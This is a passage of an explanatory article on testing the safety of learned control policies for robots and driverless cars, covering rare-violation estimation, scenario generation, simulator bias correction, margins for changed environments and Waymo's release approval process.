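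Yang and colleagues estimate the danger of a state with the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is slightly below 1. They prove an upper bound on the relative error of this estimate and show that, under certain assumptions, the bound rises as the policy becomes safer. A rising upper bound doesn't show that the error itself rises. The error of such an average also shrinks as the learner collects more runs, but part of their bound does not. The evidence for the paradox therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

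Their remedy is a second policy that tries to violate the constraint while staying close to the first. When more than 95% of recent states look safe, the second policy collects half of the data. The total number of samples stays the same, and importance weights correct for the difference between the policies. The weights are approximate because they use a single run to estimate how often each policy reaches a state. A limit on the KL divergence between the policies keeps the weights from collapsing.

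Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 tasks from Safety Gymnasium with five seeds. The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm without the second policy:

- Without it, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks, and the cost kept spiking even at the end of training.
- With it, the share of violations was about ten times higher in most tasks, and the first policy's cost stayed near zero.
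- In the four tasks where they checked the danger estimates against actual outcomes, the errors were much more tightly clustered around zero with the second policy.

This is good evidence that the extra violations help, since little else differed. It is weaker evidence that training ends with zero violations. Even if all five seeds of a task had ended without any, the 95% confidence bound would allow up to 45% of training runs to produce an unsafe policy. The method is also meant for simulators, where deliberate violations do no damage.

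Near misses also provide information when violations are scarce. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that training a driverless car's software on near misses as well as crashes improved its safety performance by 90%. The work included tests at the university's track.

### Generating scenarios where safety is uncertain

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) presents a method for finding scenarios where the available data don't show whether the policy is safe. The method uses 1,000 runs to draw two boundaries around the states that seem safe, one cautious and one generous, and treats the states between them as uncertain. A generative neural network, trained on the states the policy has encountered, produces more uncertain states. The policy's training then continues from starting points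 that are likely to lead to such states.

The method also computes a lower and an upper figure for the probability of a violation, with δ = 0.001. The table compares these figures after the first training phase with those after a second phase of equal length. Adversarial training is the strongest of the other methods overall on these tasks.

| | Four-legged robot | Pole on a cart |
|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 11–41% | 21–48% |
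| Second phase with generated scenarios | 9–18% | 10–15% |
| Second phase with ordinary PPO | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Second phase with adversarial training | 9–24% | 10–19% |

The generated scenarios lowered the upper bound on the rate of unsafe runs the most on both tasks. But the bounds were still 18% and 15%, too high to confirm that either policy was safe in at least 90% of runs.

Much of the interval's initial width comes from the method, not from a shortage of runs. If a tester counted 120 unsafe runs out of 1,000, the exact interval at a similar confidence level would be about 9% to 16%. Unlike counting, however, the boundaries indicate where the policy is safe.

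The lower figures are harder to trust because they come from a theorem that limits how high the violation probability can be, so the true probability might be below them. The bounds also assume that the runs used to compute them are representative of later operation. If a policy was trained on selected starting points, a tester therefore has to draw new runs from ordinary starting points.

### Why stored failures go stale

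Developers often keep every failure they find and replay the collection after each update. This shows whether the new policy still fails in those cases, but not where it fails for the first time.

In one experiment, He and colleagues tested policies for a simulated two-armed robot on the same 1,000 starting situations. The original policy failed in 144 of them. The update adds a second policy that takes over in situations that look risky. They compared a version of this second policy trained on situations that a risk model had selected with one trained on random situations.

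| | Trained on risky situations | Trained on random situations |
|---|---|---|
| Old failures repaired | 19 | 16 |
| New failures | 8 | 13 |
| Actual failure rate | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| Failure rate if only the 144 old failures are replayed | 12.5% | 12.8% |

The two updates look almost equally good when tested only on the old failures, but across all 1,000 situations, the first reduces the number of failures by 11 and the second by only three.

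A recorded failure can also stop being a valid test once the policy is updated. Suppose a pedestrian stepped back because the car approached fast under the old policy. If the new policy slows the car down but the simulator replays the pedestrian's recorded path, the pedestrian still steps back. The replay may then show a collision that couldn't happen, or miss one that could. A simulator that recomputes the pedestrian's response avoids this problem, provided its model of pedestrians is accurate.

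Failure patterns sometimes carry over to slightly different scenarios. When Warner and colleagues moved the point at which the other vehicle cuts in by 5 m in either direction, the trained adversary still caused a collision in every run. However, the truck's software was the same in all these runs, so the result doesn't show that the pattern would survive an update.

Old failures are still useful starting points for a new search. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* describes a related method, which uses results from a proxy system that takes fewer resources to run to predict where the system under test will fail. An earlier version of the policy could serve as a similar proxy. *Physical AI* recommends testing the updated policy on more than the original failure. In its example, after a robot fails at a drawer, engineers retrain the policy and then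 test it on other drawers, both at the same site and elsewhere.

### When the simulator is wrong

The same example shows a more basic problem. When the engineers first rebuild the scene in simulation from the robot's logs and a scan, the simulated robot opens the drawer without difficulty, so no search in that simulator would have found the failure.

A simulation test checks a guarantee only on the runs the simulator produces. If simulated pedestrians always give way, as the other aircraft did in the quadcopter test, the measured safety rate applies only to pedestrians who always give way.

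Researchers often check a simulator by comparing how several policies perform in simulation and in reality. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system for building simulated scenes, reports these success rates for three robot policies:

| Policy | Stacking dishes: real | Simulated | Storing a marker: real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% | 48% | 4% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 60% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

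The correlation between real and simulated results is about 0.9 for both tasks, and the simulator never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but its success rates are far too low. *DreamFAR* (2026), a learned simulator, has the opposite bias. Its results correlate with real-robot results at 0.71 but tend to be too high. A simulator with either bias can help a developer choose between policies, but it can't show whether a policy meets a 90% limit, because that depends on the actual success rate.

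### Correcting the estimate with real runs

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to measure the simulator's bias. Their method, SureSim, recreates each real run in simulation, so that every real result has a simulated partner. The estimate is then

average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

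Suppose a policy is safe in 97% of 2,000 simulated runs. In 60 paired runs, it is safe 58 times in simulation but only 54 times in reality. Subtracting the difference of 4/60, or 6.7 percentage points, gives an estimated real safety rate of 90.3%. SureSim makes this correction and computes a confidence interval that is valid for any number of pairs and however bad the simulator is, though a bad simulator makes the interval wider.

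Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robot arms that pick up toy kitchen items, using 60 pairs of real and simulated runs plus hundreds or thousands of additional simulated runs. For one policy, the real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, and the 90% interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Real trials alone would have needed over 25% more runs on hardware to achieve the same narrowing. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving in real trials was over 20%. When they restricted that policy to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulator no longer helped.

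When simulated and real results match more closely, simulation can further reduce the number of real tests needed. *Sim2Val* (2025) reconstructs recorded drives in a simulator and estimates measures such as the closest distance to another vehicle, using control variates, a standard way of reducing random variation. With a correlation of 0.995, 138 real samples gave as narrow an interval as 807 would have without the simulator. Badithela and colleagues caution that the method's intervals aren't guaranteed for small samples, and in their own tests the intervals became less reliable as they added simulated runs.

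*X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to predict test results from a car's camera image and motion. One case study estimates a driving policy's accuracy in Germany, as an example of a new region with limited test data.

These savings apply to average performance and largely disappear for rare failures. Suppose all 60 pairs agree and none contains a failure. At 95% confidence, simulation and reality could still disagree in up to 4.9% of runs. Even after a million simulated runs without a failure, the real failure rate could therefore be as high as about 4.9%, the same limit that the 60 real runs give on their own. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 pairs without a disagreement.

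The correction is also specific to the policy that produced the paired simulated and real runs. In the dish-stacking task, the simulator underestimates π0's success rate by 66 percentage points and π0.5's by 36. Adding π0's correction to π0.5's simulated success rate would give 130%. After an update, a tester therefore needs new real runs, or evidence that the update hasn't changed the simulator's bias.

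### Wider margins for changed environments

A designer can make the controller more cautious instead of correcting the test. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) widens the conformal margins described earlier to allow for changes in the environment, such as in traffic or visibility. The reasoning is the same as for the rule with κ, which allows for a change of policy instead.

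A single allowance that covered every possible environment would be very large. Rahaman and colleagues use a smaller one by measuring an indicator of current conditions, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial prediction errors for those conditions, and the controller calibrates on them. The allowance then only has to cover the difference between the artificial errors and the real ones.

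One simulation placed a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two others. In the calibration data the other vehicles drove almost straight, and in ten test environments they drifted sideways by increasing amounts. The controller recognised the environment by the vehicles' average sideways speed. The target was 90%.

| Margin | Result when the vehicle plans once and doesn't replan |
|---|---|
| Calibrated once on the original environment | Frequent collisions |
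| Calibrated on artificial errors, no allowance | Some collisions |
| Artificial errors plus an allowance, computed in either of two ways | Near-perfect safety and at least the target coverage in all ten environments |

As in several of the earlier simulations, collisions became rarer when the vehicle replanned at every step, even with the margins that had lost coverage.

The generative model had trained on five of the ten environments, and four of the other five lay between them, so the experiment mainly tests whether the method works within the range of its training environments, not outside it. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how large the allowance must be without prior knowledge of the new environment. They leave changes caused by the controller's own behaviour to future work. For a policy that keeps learning, a designer would have to combine their allowance with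 one for those changes.

### Releasing new software for driverless cars

All these problems occur in driverless cars, which operate among people and receive repeated software updates. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published more about its approval process than most driverless car companies.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company decides whether a new deployment is ready. The company assesses the remaining risk, which must not be unreasonable. The process covers new areas and vehicles and, according to Future Transport News, major software upgrades.

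Waymo uses twelve criteria to help show that its system meets its stated requirements and performs well where it will operate (Waymo, 2025). CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company's further aims of reducing known risks and monitoring for new ones. The company also says that no single metric or method is enough. The results feed into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

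Simulation is a large part of the evidence. In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2024) reported tens of billions of simulated miles, compared with tens of millions of autonomous miles on public roads.

Suppose a company that uses a similar process and as much simulation releases an update. One of its cars then drives into a freeway construction closure and tries to get around patrol cars holding back traffic. The car hits nothing and nobody is hurt.

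A formal approval process and billions of simulated miles don't show whether the simulations included a closed freeway with patrol cars across the lanes, or how the software behaved if they did. The failure could have come from a missing scenario, a simulated scene that was too easy, or a known risk that the company judged acceptable, and each would need a different remedy.

A simulation test can miss failures in situations the simulator never generates, however many miles it covers. Ten billion miles without a failure would be strong evidence about how the car handles the situations the simulator does generate. But if none of those situations includes a patrol car holding back traffic, another ten billion miles won't show how the car reacts to one.

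Crash statistics can also miss such a failure. They usually average over all kinds of roads and several software versions, so a version that handles closures badly could barely change the average, especially if no one is hurt. Driving into a closed road violates a constraint, but a test that counts only collisions would record the trip as safe.

A software repair is another update, so it can introduce new failures elsewhere. Replaying the road closure would show only whether the repair works there. Testers would also need a fresh sample of ordinary freeway driving and a set of other closures with different layouts, police signals and traffic. They would need to choose those closures after the software is frozen.
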